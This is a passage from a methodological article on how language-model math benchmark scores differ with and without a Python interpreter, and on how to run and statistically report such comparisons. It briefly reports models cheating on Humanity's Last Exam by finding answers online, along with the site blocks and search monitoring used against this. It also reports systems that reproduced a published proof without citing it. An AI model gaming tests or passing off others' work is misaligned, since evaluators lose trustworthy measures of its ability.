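Pages that repeat a model's results often leave out its scores without tools. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page lists the model's AIME scores of 99.1% with Python and 100% in a mode that combines several attempts, but omits its 94.5% without tools. Moonshot's announcement of K2.6 on its Kimi site features the model's MathVision score with Python, while the Hugging Face page gives the scores with and without Python.

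Copied figures can also change. *AgentMath* lists 83.0% for o4-mini on HMMT without tools, while OpenAI's table gives 85.0%. Both may be correct for different runs, but if a reader took the tool-free score from one source and the Python score from the other, the estimated gain from Python would be off by two points.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives its results in one table and describes the test methods on a separate page. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face (July 2026) has the most convenient format, with the scores without and with tools in the same cell for five tests. It lists Python as the tool for the tests with images, and a more general set of tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects.

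### What changes along with the interpreter

Even when a developer reports scores with and without tools, the difference between them may reflect more than the interpreter. According to its notes on K2 Thinking, Moonshot averaged 32 runs of AIME without tools and 16 with Python, and capped the model's thinking at 96,000 tokens. Averaging over fewer runs makes a score less precise but doesn't push it up or down. The cap is more of a concern because the model can still think for different lengths beneath it. If it thought for longer when it had Python, the 4.6-point gain includes the effect of that extra thinking.

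In Moonshot's "heavy" mode, the model makes eight attempts in parallel and combines them into one answer. This brought K2 Thinking's AIME score to 100% and its HMMT score to 97.5%. The difference between a plain score and a heavy score therefore includes the effects of repeated sampling and combining the answers. For GPT-5, the heavy scores are those of GPT-5 Pro, a version OpenAI built to use more computation.

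A model's scores with and without tools may come from different laboratories. Moonshot lists DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, at 89.3% on AIME 2025 without tools and 58.1% with Python. It took the first score from published results and ran the second test itself. The 31-point drop is far larger than any in the controlled algebra comparisons. Moonshot doesn't explain it, but the model may have run without its long reasoning when tools were switched on. The result is poor evidence that Python made DeepSeek worse at mathematics.

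The test setup can affect a model's score as much as tools do. In the paper that introduced IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, GPT-5 scored 65.6% without tools. Moonshot ran the same test through OpenAI's official interface, also without tools, and got 76%. The difference of about 10 points is twice what GPT-5 gained from tools on AIME.

Web search is a bigger problem, because a model may find the answer online. K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with search, Python and web browsing when Moonshot blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets. Without the block it scored 51.3%. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI blocked sites where it had seen models cheat, used another model to flag suspicious searches, and counted the flagged attempts as wrong.

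The scores may not match what users get, either. Moonshot warns that the chat version of K2 Thinking had fewer tools and made fewer calls to them, so it might not reproduce the published results.

### Independent evaluators

Independent evaluators can test every model under the same conditions, but they disagree with developers about whether models should use Python on AIME at all. In its report on xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI argued that readers should disregard the AIME and HMMT scores with Python, because the organisers wrote these problems for people working by hand and did not try to keep them hard for someone with a computer. Epoch gave Problem 15 as an example. xAI paid for the report, though Epoch kept editorial control.

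Epoch is right that Python can turn a hard problem into an easy one. The scores are still useful for measuring whether a model can recognise such a problem and write the program, and OpenAI presented them that way. They are weak evidence of whether one model is better at mathematics than another that had no interpreter.

MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, supplied the AIME and HMMT results that Epoch used. Those tests evidently ran without Python, because no model solved Problem 15, and at least one would have with Python. For proof-based competitions, MathArena uses human graders who follow a standard rubric and don't know which model wrote each solution. xAI graded Grok 4 Heavy's solutions to the 2025 US olympiad internally and reported a score of 61.9%. Epoch noted that no AI company at the time met the standard of blind grading by outsiders.

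The setup can still affect scores when grading is blind. On the 2025 IMO, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and choose the best through head-to-head comparisons. Grok 4 scored 12%, partly because many of its responses gave an answer with no proof. With a short prompt that xAI suggested from the model's training, it scored 21%. MathArena published both results and explained the change.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may be a more extreme case. In MathArena's test, it got full marks on only one IMO problem, in two of its four attempts. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, claimed that the same model scored about 83% with prompts and supporting software but no further training. That would match the results Google and OpenAI announced for unreleased experimental systems. Epoch had not checked Yang's claim in depth but found it plausible. If the claim is right, the improvement came entirely from the setup.

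Two other evaluators, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, supplied some of the rival models' scores in Moonshot's November 2025 comparison. Moonshot lists both as sources but doesn't mark which scores came from them, so readers can't easily tell under what conditions a score was measured.

### FrontierMath

Epoch's own benchmark, FrontierMath, takes the opposite approach from a tool-free AIME test and gives every model Python. The problems are original and mostly private, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* publishes the complete prompt along with the limits:

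- Each Python call can run for up to 30 seconds and doesn't remember variables from earlier calls.
- The model can use SymPy 1.13.3 and seven other libraries for numerical work, number theory and graphs.
- An attempt ends at 1,000,000 tokens, counting both input and output. From 660,000 tokens, the model has to submit an answer in its next message.

These conditions differ from those in other tests that offer "Python". The gpt-oss models, for example, had a notebook that kept its variables between calls. The time limit also affects which searches are possible. A plain Python loop over the 387 million triples in Problem 15 would exceed it, but the method that checks pairs would finish easily.

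FrontierMath answers are short Python functions that often return an integer or a SymPy expression. Epoch allows each function up to 30 seconds to run, so even a model without a Python tool could leave a final calculation to the grading software. A text-only version of the benchmark would need a different answer format.

Publishing setup details helps because FrontierMath scores have varied widely between setups. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems when prompted to use Python. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch measured 11% for the same model at the same reasoning effort, using its setup at the time. Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computation or a different selection of problems. Without OpenAI's full setup, Epoch couldn't tell which explained the difference.

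Repeated attempts also change which problems a model solves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 hardest problems. The model solved six with web search and code in OpenAI's app, and six with Epoch's usual setup. It solved four problems both times, so the two runs covered eight different problems. Both runs scored 13%, but one run with each setup is too few to tell the effect of search from chance.

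OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, which could give its models an advantage. Epoch AI checked for this in early 2026 in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tier 4, the hardest group, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI has all the problems but not all the solutions, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. An advantage would produce the opposite of the Tier 4 result, but 20 unseen problems are too few to rule one out.

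On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a revised version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 43 in Tier 4. Scores from before and after the revision are therefore not directly comparable. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, which included problems that Epoch later corrected or removed.

The score on the old Tier 4 rose from 13% for GPT-5 Pro to 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch's standard setup includes Python, so scores like these don't measure how much models would have improved without it.

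Epoch AI's newer project, a collection of unsolved problems, gives models still more help. *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists Python, a command line and web search, with four runs per problem and a budget of one million output tokens for each. This setup suits the project's aim of finding out whether AI can solve the problems at all, but it also makes it harder to tell which part of the setup led to a success.

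## What a score with tools measures

How many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by none of 2, 3 and 5? A solver working by hand can use inclusion and exclusion. There are 500 multiples of 2, 333 of 3 and 200 of 5, which add up to 1,033. This total counts some integers more than once, so the solver subtracts the 166 multiples of 6, the 100 multiples of 10 and the 66 multiples of 15. The 33 multiples of 30 are now not counted at all, so the solver adds them back. That makes 734 integers divisible by at least one of the three numbers, and leaves 266 divisible by none.

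With Python, a model can get the same answer from one line:

```python
print(sum(1 for n in range(1, 1001) if n % 2 and n % 3 and n % 5))
```

A program can count the integers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by none of 2, 3 and 5 by testing each integer, without using inclusion and exclusion. To write it, the model has to express "none of" as a logical condition and know that Python's range stops just before its upper limit. If the model writes "or" instead of "and", the program prints 967. If it sets the upper limit to 1000 instead of 1001, the program skips the last integer but still prints the correct answer, 266, because 1,000 is even. A model working by hand is more likely to forget to add back the multiples of 30, which gives 299. A right answer is therefore evidence of basic programming skill when the model uses code, and of a counting technique when it works by hand.

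The two versions become more alike if the question goes up to a trillion. The loop would then run for many hours, so a model with Python would also need a shortcut. One is to notice that the pattern repeats every 30 integers, with 8 in each block that qualify, which leads to a count of 266,666,666,666.

### A problem that no search can settle

On some problems, trying cases cannot replace an argument, however fast the computer is. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a test made of research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, includes one such problem. Each coin in a set lands heads with probability p, and the coins' weights add up to 1. For which p is there a probability of at least p that the coins landing heads have a total weight of at least p, however many coins there are and whatever their weights?

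At p = 0.4, three coins of equal weight are a counterexample. One head weighs only 1/3, so at least two coins must land heads, and the probability of that is 35.2%. A program that tried small cases would find this almost at once, which would rule out 0.4. At p = 0.3, a program would probably never find a counterexample, but it couldn't show that none exists by trying more cases, because there are infinitely many ways to choose the weights. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed the problem, and their proof covers only values of p up to 10^(−46). They suspected that a proof for every p up to 1/3 might be as hard as fully settling a related conjecture that had been open for almost 40 years.

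When a general claim is false, a search can settle it by finding a counterexample. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and said that he had found it using Claude Fable 5 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A few lines of SymPy can check such a counterexample by computing one determinant and showing that two different points have the same image. Finding this one may have taken much more than a search. Counterexamples are a minority of research results, though. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 among the 372 research results that OpenAI released in October 2026, and most of the 372 are general proofs.

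### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test score supports the claims people base on it. The construct is the ability the test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. The review recommends, among other things, that a benchmark measure the intended ability and nothing else. As a test of inclusion and exclusion, the question about 2, 3 and 5 meets that standard reasonably well when the model works by hand, but fails it when the model can use Python. Python is not a problem if the question is meant to test whether the model can get correct counts.

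*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. The first, convergent validity, is whether scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together. The second, discriminant validity, is whether the pattern of correlations separates that ability from others.

Scores with and without tools usually rise together, because strong models tend to do well at both. In Moonshot's MathVision comparison, the five models ranked in the same order with and without Python. But on the problems that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost level without tools and 19 points apart with them. The score with tools must therefore depend on something that the tool-free score barely reflects, perhaps skill in using Python or the quality of each company's interpreter.

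### Three views of the right score

On one view, the score without tools is the right measure of a model's own mathematics. Epoch AI comes closest to this view when it argues that readers should disregard AIME and HMMT scores obtained with Python, because the setters wrote the problems for people working by hand. Python is also the same software whichever model calls it, and Tong and colleagues traced the gain in their tests to running code rather than writing it. On this view, counting the points gained with Python as the model's mathematics credits the model with computation that Python did.

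Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tend toward a similar view. They use each model's tool-free solutions as the baseline for its reasoning, although they accept code for exact calculation.

Others think a model should be tested with its tools, because that is how people use it. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026), the first batch of the same project, allowed "unfettered access to outside resources" to bring the test closer to real use. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi et al., 2025) gave models Python, SymPy, SageMath and web search for the same reason. Mathematicians use computers for long calculations, so a test that forces a model to do them without tools predicts little about its usefulness. Supporters can also argue that choosing a computation and setting it up correctly is itself mathematical reasoning.

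On this view, it is hard to say where the system ends. In First Proof's October 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems for $36 (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil, which combines Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, solved 9 for $1,888. People can use both systems, but few will spend $1,888 on ten problems.

A third view is that neither score is right for every purpose. Bean and colleagues' definition leads to this view because it ties validity to the claim as well as to the test. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, reports a similar remark by Terence Tao that what AI can do depends on the testing methodology. Riehl's own example is a model that writes several solutions and submits the one it rates best. She compares this to several students who work separately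 and hand in only the best paper.

An engineer who needs correct integrals should look at scores with SymPy, measured in a setup like the one used at work. A school that wants a tutor to explain inclusion and exclusion needs to know whether the model can write the derivation, which a final-answer score with Python doesn't measure. Choosing the score to fit the use seems the most defensible of the three views, but it's also the easiest to use as an excuse. Developers often publish a score without saying what it is meant to show, and many readers will take it as a measure of general mathematical ability.

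### Whether formulation counts as reasoning

The question about 2, 3 and 5 is nearly a program already, so the model has almost nothing to formulate. In the polygon problem described earlier, the model had to do most of the mathematics before Python could test anything, and it made its mistake at that stage. A score with tools counts each problem as one point, however much formulation it requires, so people who agree that formulation is reasoning can still disagree about how much of a given score reflects it.

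Scores without tools have the opposite fault, because they count an attempt as a failure even when the model found the right method but couldn't carry out the calculation. In Tong and colleagues' tests, models often wrote a correct program but couldn't work out its result themselves.

Arithmetic may not be part of the construct in the first place. Bean and colleagues note that the creators of GSM8K saw calculation as a possible confounder and gave their model a calculator. They would prefer to build the calculation into the grading, so that every model gets the same help. The model would answer with an expression, and the grading script would evaluate it. For the question about 2, 3 and 5, the model would write

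1000 − 500 − 333 − 200 + 166 + 100 + 66 − 33

and get full credit for the method without doing the sum. The script would have to reject loops, or the model could simply submit the one-line program as its answer.

Allowing Python in a competition is a much bigger change than allowing a calculator, so the comparison with calculators in human examinations is limited. Bean and colleagues describe AIME as a calculator-free exam whose setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. They infer that a good AIME score wouldn't predict how a model does with larger numbers, so a tool-free AIME score isn't much of a test of calculation. A basic calculator would hardly change the question about 2, 3 and 5, because the student would still need inclusion and exclusion to know what to add, whereas Python removes the need for that method.

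### Whether a text-only ban is natural

A score without tools may reflect how well a model works without them as well as how much mathematics it knows. The clearest case is the smaller model that Cheng and colleagues trained only on solutions with code, whose text-only score fell by 20 points. The same training had taught it to leave the calculation to Python, so it would be odd to treat the lower score as the true measure of its mathematics.

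Some people use models without an interpreter. For them, a model that performs badly without one is worse, whatever the cause. This is a good reason to report the text score, but it supports only a claim about usefulness in that setting, which is weaker than the claim about the model's own mathematics.

Without Python, a reasoning model could still search by going through all 1,000 integers in text. At ten tokens each, this would take 10,000 tokens, and Moonshot allowed K2 Thinking 96,000 on AIME. The model could also list the first 30 integers, notice that 8 qualify, and extend the pattern without knowing why it repeats.

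Even when tools are banned, a score may not measure a single model working alone. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, a report on First Proof's second batch, describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models combined in one opaque system. Developers and academics also use language models to check a base model's work and push it to keep trying. It is hard to see why checking by SymPy should not count as the system's own mathematics if checking by a second language model does.

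### Whether short answers reward search

Schmitt and colleagues object to tests that grade only the final answer, because a model can reach it by a shortcut without fully solving the problem. One of their own problems illustrates the difference. The model must find a closed formula, valid for every g ≥ 2, for the number of stable graphs (objects from algebraic geometry) of genus g with exactly three edges. In follow-up questions, it must give the number for g = 3, 8 and 10,000.

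GPT-5 submitted a closed formula, while Grok 4 submitted a brief sketch with a formula that still required adding up terms from 1 to g. Grok 4's formula doesn't answer the main question, but with Python it is enough to answer all three follow-up questions, since adding 10,000 terms takes only a moment.

People who favor testing models with tools can accept all this and blame the answer format. A short-answer test also rewards a model without tools for guessing a formula from small cases. Python makes such guesses easier and more reliable, so this flaw in the format matters more when models can use Python.

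### Tests that grade the proof

When a test grades the whole argument, a model can search for the answer, but finding it is not enough. Several such tests allow tools, though they differ in how much they specify.

| Test | Who or what checks the proof | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| IMProofBench (2025) | The author of the problem | Python with SymPy, SageMath, a command line and web search |
| First Proof, first batch (February 2026) | No formal grading | Unrestricted, including web search |
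| First Proof, second batch (June 2026) | Two or three expert referees | Internet access for calling models and limited fetching, such as papers; no entry condition on running code |
| First Proof, third batch (October 2026) | Expert referees | Depends on each system's software |
| ProofBench | Lean | Search of Lean's mathematics library, and running Lean code |
| FrontierMath Erdős (2026) | Lean | The same published software for every model |

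None of the five entry conditions for First Proof's second batch concerns running code. For the third batch, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) names the base models in each system and links to most of the source code, but doesn't list the tools. A First Proof score is good evidence that a system can write a proof, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without an interpreter.

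On the coin problem, proof grading tested the argument as well as the answer. An earlier version of ProofCouncil gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for two infinite families of values, one of which appeared to be new. The referees asked only for minor revisions. Another system's solution failed because it relied on a false lemma, to which the referees constructed a counterexample. On a short-answer test, a guess based on numerical trials might have scored as well as either solution.

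IMProofBench has 31 problems with both human marks for the proof and automatic marks for short follow-up answers, so the two can be compared directly. Grok 4 scored 52% on the short answers and GPT-5 scored 42%, but GPT-5 did slightly better on the proofs. Across the attempts, the correlation between the two kinds of mark was 0.45, so one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Part of the mismatch comes from coarse marking, since graders gave each proof a whole number from 0 to 3. Grok 4 also tended to submit a bare answer despite repeated instructions to write a full proof, so its proof marks may understate what it had worked out.

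Most errors in these proofs were not the kind that Python prevents. Logical errors were the most common type and calculation mistakes were rare, as expected when models have software for calculations and the problems call for proofs. Schmitt and colleagues had also told contributors to avoid computational problems. Choosing non-computational proof problems and grading the argument addresses most of the worry about search while letting models keep their tools.

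Lean is stricter than a human referee, because it accepts a search over cases only with a proof that the search covers every case. In Vals AI's *ProofBench*, models can test partial proofs in Lean as often as they like before submitting a final version. Adamczewski and Bloom ask models to prove or disprove 68 open problems in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four models scored 0%. A model that uses a program to find a counterexample can still earn full credit, and should, because a counterexample is a complete disproof.

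Proof grading is less effective against another kind of search, searching the literature. Three systems in First Proof's second batch solved a geometry problem by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a similar theorem about paper Möbius bands, and two of them didn't cite his paper. The systems may have found the proof online, or they may have reproduced it from their training, which a ban on tools would not have prevented. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues had warned in the first batch that it is hard to separate solving a problem from searching the literature. In the third batch, the referees scored attribution separately from correctness and judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions.

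## How to run and report a comparison with and without tools

A report that gives one model's scores with and without tools on the same set of problems is useful to readers who disagree about which score matters. The difference between the scores measures the interpreter's effect only if everything else stayed the same, so most of the effort goes into keeping other conditions fixed or measuring how much they changed.

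### Three conditions

An evaluator should run every problem in at least three conditions:

- No tool: the software offers no interpreter, and the model answers in text.
- Tool optional: the model can call Python and decides for itself whether to do so.
- Tool required: the prompt tells the model to run code on every problem.

The optional condition is closest to how people use deployed models, so its score minus the no-tool score is the most useful measure of tool gain. The required condition tests how well the model chooses when to run code. ASyMOB had no optional condition, so it couldn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash would have avoided its drop in score if using Python had been optional.

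For the no-tool condition, removing the interpreter is safer than telling the model not to use it. The evaluator also has to decide whether the model may write code that nobody runs. Otherwise the prompts should match as closely as possible, because Cheng and colleagues found that instructions about Python can lower a score even when the model hardly calls it. Some difference is hard to avoid. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which tested whether models reject flawed items, added a Python tool in one condition and also dropped the prompt's instruction to work closed-book.

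Every attempt should count toward the condition it was assigned to, even if the model didn't use the tool. A model told to run code may not do so on problems that look easy, and excluding those attempts would leave a harder set of problems than in the other conditions. Attempts that crash or run out of tokens should count as wrong, and the report should include their number.

It also helps to run the conditions over the same days and through the same API provider, the company that serves the model to other people's software. Epoch AI names bugs and instabilities at these providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors. If all the no-tool attempts ran on a day when the provider had a fault, the resulting lower scores would look like a gain from tools.

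### Tokens, time and attempts

An interpreter can change how long a model works on a problem, as it did in the SageMath comparison, and a shared token limit doesn't prevent this. The report should therefore give the average number of tokens used in each condition, including the output the model reads from the interpreter.

If the tool condition used many more tokens, the evaluator can repeat the no-tool condition at a higher reasoning effort. Suppose a model scores 65% without tools, using 12,000 tokens per problem, and 75% with Python, using 20,000. If higher effort raises the no-tool score to 73% at about 20,000 tokens, Python adds only 2 points at about the same length. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), intergovernmental guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends reporting the effort setting next to the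 results and notes that extra effort can matter especially in advanced mathematics.

Running time is a separate budget, because a model allowed 15 calls of up to 30 seconds each can search for seven and a half minutes while writing only a few lines. Both conditions should also allow the same number of attempts. Letting a model repair a crashed program is part of using the tool, but restarting the whole problem after a crash gives the tool condition an extra attempt.

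Evaluators often adjust their prompts after seeing early results. Each condition should get about the same amount of tuning, because otherwise the tool gain may come from a better prompt. In its guidance, the Network recommends tuning on separate problems and suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the problems for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It adds in a footnote that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. With 100 problems, this split would leave only 20 to 30 for the comparison, too few to detect most tool gains. When the test set is small, it is better to tune on problems from another source, such as an earlier year of the same competition.

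### What to disclose

The test setup affects both scores and the difference between them, so a reader needs at least the following.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, reasoning effort, sampling settings and dates | Providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision |
| Full prompt for each condition | Wording can change a score without any code running |
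| Python and SymPy versions | A call that works in one version may fail or return a different form in another |
| Other installed libraries | A solver library can supply a whole algorithm in one line |
| Whether variables persist between calls | If they don't, the model has to write earlier code again |
| Network access | The model might find the answer online or install more libraries |
| Time and memory limits for each call | These determine which searches can finish |
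| Limits on calls and on the length of returned output | The software may cut off a long exact expression before the model reads it |
| Token limit, and what happens when the model reaches it | Unfinished attempts usually count as wrong |
| Answer checker, and how many answers it could not read | Reading failures may be more common in one condition |

Turning off network access is the simplest way to stop a model from looking up answers. A comparison about Python rarely needs network access.

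Evaluators should test the answer checker before the main run. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench, a well-known test of AI agents, counted empty responses as successes. An evaluator can catch such faults by submitting blank answers, wrong answers and correct answers in unusual forms. A model with Python may copy Python's output as `2*sqrt(2)` or 2.8284271, while a model working in text would probably write 2√2. If the checker accepts only some of these forms, it will create a difference between the conditions or hide one.

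### Published guidance

Guidance on reporting evaluations has multiplied since 2025, but much of it barely covers interpreters. The Network's document leaves tool use out of its scope and refers readers to other sources, including a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers both language models and agents. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, NIST asks evaluators to consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Results for each problem make a paired analysis possible, and transcripts show what the model did with its code.

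*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is more specific about tools, although it covers evaluations of chemical and biological risks. Under its reporting criteria, a model report should list the tools provided or state that there were none, and do the same for scaffolding, the software that organises a model's calls. The report should also give sampling settings and resource limits. Stating "none" is useful because a report that doesn't mention tools can mean either that the model had none or that nobody recorded them. But a description of the setup is enough to satisfy the items on tools, so a developer could report a single score without comparing runs with and without tools.

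*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers studying a tool built around a language model to describe its full architecture, its prompts and its catalogue of tools. *EvalCards* (2025) calls for reports to separate results obtained with a plain prompt from those obtained with other strategies.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already provides a short public format, a table that gives the number of questions, the number of repeats and the scoring method for each test, with a tick or cross for tool use. The tick or cross makes it hard to confuse scores obtained with tools and those obtained without them, but the table should also list the tools' libraries and limits.

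*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds two recommendations relevant to published tool gains. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, which matters when a developer runs its competitors' models, and keep some of the test set private so that later models can't train on it.

### What to count

Besides the scores, the report should give the share of attempts in which the model ran code and the share of those runs that crashed or timed out. Readers need both figures to interpret a small gain, because the model may have hardly used Python, or half its programs may have crashed.

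When running code is optional, comparing attempts that used it with attempts that didn't is misleading, because the model probably ran code more often on harder problems. It is more useful to take the problems where the model had Python but ran nothing, and compare its score on them with its no-tool score on the same problems. If the score with Python available is well below the no-tool score, the prompt is a likely cause.

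Results by subject show whether a gain comes from algebra, geometry or a few counting problems that a loop can solve. Each subject usually has few problems, so these results are better for suggesting further tests than for drawing conclusions.

The report should also state how many problems the model solved only with the tool and how many it solved only without it. If Python helped on 30 problems and hurt on 20, a user would want to know which 20.

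Some of these changes happen without any tool. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* includes a retest under an unchanged prompt. On one group of 18 flawed items, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on seven items, four in one direction and three in the other. Running the no-tool condition twice gives an estimate of this variation. Without that estimate, an evaluator may blame Python for problems that the model would sometimes have missed anyway. The two-out-of-three rule that Yang and colleagues applied to their no-tool attempts is another way to limit this problem.

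### The statistics on 100 problems

Suppose that a model attempts 100 problems once without Python and once with Python optional.

| | Solved without tool | Not solved without tool |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with tool | 60 | 15 |
| Not solved with tool | 5 | 20 |

The model scores 75 with Python and 65 without it, so the tool gain is 10 points. The scores could differ by chance even if Python had no effect, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same problem.

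The usual check is the exact McNemar test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with a general one. The test ignores the 80 problems with the same result in both conditions, because they don't show which condition is better. Of the other 20, 15 were solved only with the tool. If the tool made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to favor either condition, and the chance of 15 or more favoring the tool would be 2.07%. The test doubles this figure to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, which gives p = 0.04. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the tool has no effect, not the probability that the tool has no effect.

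An interval shows how large the gain might be. If g is the number of problems gained, l the number lost and n the total, the standard error of the gain is

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n,

a formula that *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Here it is √(20 − 1)/100, or 4.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. The tool probably helps, but the data fit a negligible gain nearly as well as a very large one.

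The formula relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred problems. The approximation does little harm in this example, because Newcombe's method, which is designed for small samples, gives a similar interval of about 1 to 19 points. The approximation is less trustworthy when only a handful of problems change.

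Treating the two scores as if they came from different problems would waste information, and the interval for the difference would run from −2.6 to 22.6 points, which includes zero. For the same reason, readers shouldn't judge a tool gain by whether the intervals around the two scores overlap, a comparison that ISED uses to illustrate uncertainty. Here those intervals are about 66 to 82 and 55 to 74, and they overlap a good deal even though the paired test finds a difference. Anthropic also recommends analysing paired differences.

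A smaller test with the same gain can be much less informative. If 5 of 30 problems are gained and 2 are lost, the score again rises by 10 points. But only seven problems changed, and seven coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 45% of the time (p = 0.45). A split of 6 to 1 would still give p = 0.13, so all seven changes would have to be gains for p to fall below the usual 0.05.

If adding tools changes whether the model's answer is correct on about a fifth of the problems, an evaluator needs around 160 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points with the same probability takes over 600 problems, more than MATH500 contains. Evaluators should do this calculation before measuring a strong model's gain on one year of AIME.

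Three conditions make three pairs, so a team that tests all three pairs and reports the best result has three chances of a lucky one. Holm's correction, which is available in the free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With three comparisons, a smallest p-value of 0.04 would become 0.12. The team can avoid this correction by naming one main comparison in writing before the run and labelling the others exploratory.

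Error bars also need a label. In this example, "10 ± 4.4" gives a standard error and "10 ± 8.5" gives a 95% interval. A reader who mistakes the first for the second will be far too confident. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, most published error bars for AI tests lack a clear label, and only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

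### Repeated attempts at each problem

When a model attempts each problem several times, the problem should remain the unit of analysis. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts with the tool and 3 of 8 without it, the difference for that problem is 0.375. The tool gain is the average of these differences over all problems, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of problems.

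The common mistake is to treat 100 problems with ten attempts each as 1,000 independent results. In the extreme case, where the model gives the same answer on all ten attempts at each problem, the extra 900 results contain no new information, and the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The simple McNemar test doesn't apply to averages, but a permutation test follows the same logic. If the tool made no difference, the labels "with" and "without" would be interchangeable on each problem. The test therefore flips the sign of each problem's difference at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. A bootstrap gives the confidence interval by drawing problems at random with replacement, keeping all the attempts at a problem together, and recalculating the gain each time. Tong and colleagues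 resampled their 1,113 problems rather than the 20,034 sets of paired results they had from six models and three repeats.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model's answers changing between attempts, from data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. Averaging more attempts per problem reduces only prediction noise. On a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for p to fall below 0.05 in an unpaired comparison. Comparing the models question by question (pairing) lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

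Those figures come from comparisons between models, which tend to do badly on the same questions. An interpreter may help a lot on some problems and not at all on others, so data noise could be larger in a comparison with and without tools, and averaging would then help less.

If D is the variance from the choice of problems (data noise) and P is the variance from answers changing between attempts (prediction noise), then the average difference over n problems with k attempts each has a variance of (D + P/k)/n. For a fixed total of n × k attempts, this variance is smallest when k is 1, so a fixed budget is better spent on new problems than on repeats, as long as good new problems are available. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so repeats are the only option there. If the standard error from data noise is half that from prediction noise at one attempt per problem, eight attempts per problem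 shrink the total standard error by 45%, and no number of attempts could shrink it by more than 55%.

An evaluator who cares only about these 30 problems can ignore data noise, but one making a claim about competition problems in general has to include it. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses mix up different notions of performance, so the evaluator should state which of the two claims the interval supports.

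Averaging scores over repeated samples leaves the expected score unchanged, but taking the most common of eight answers can raise or lower it. A report should give the average first and list majority-vote or pass@k scores separately.

### Checks for stronger claims

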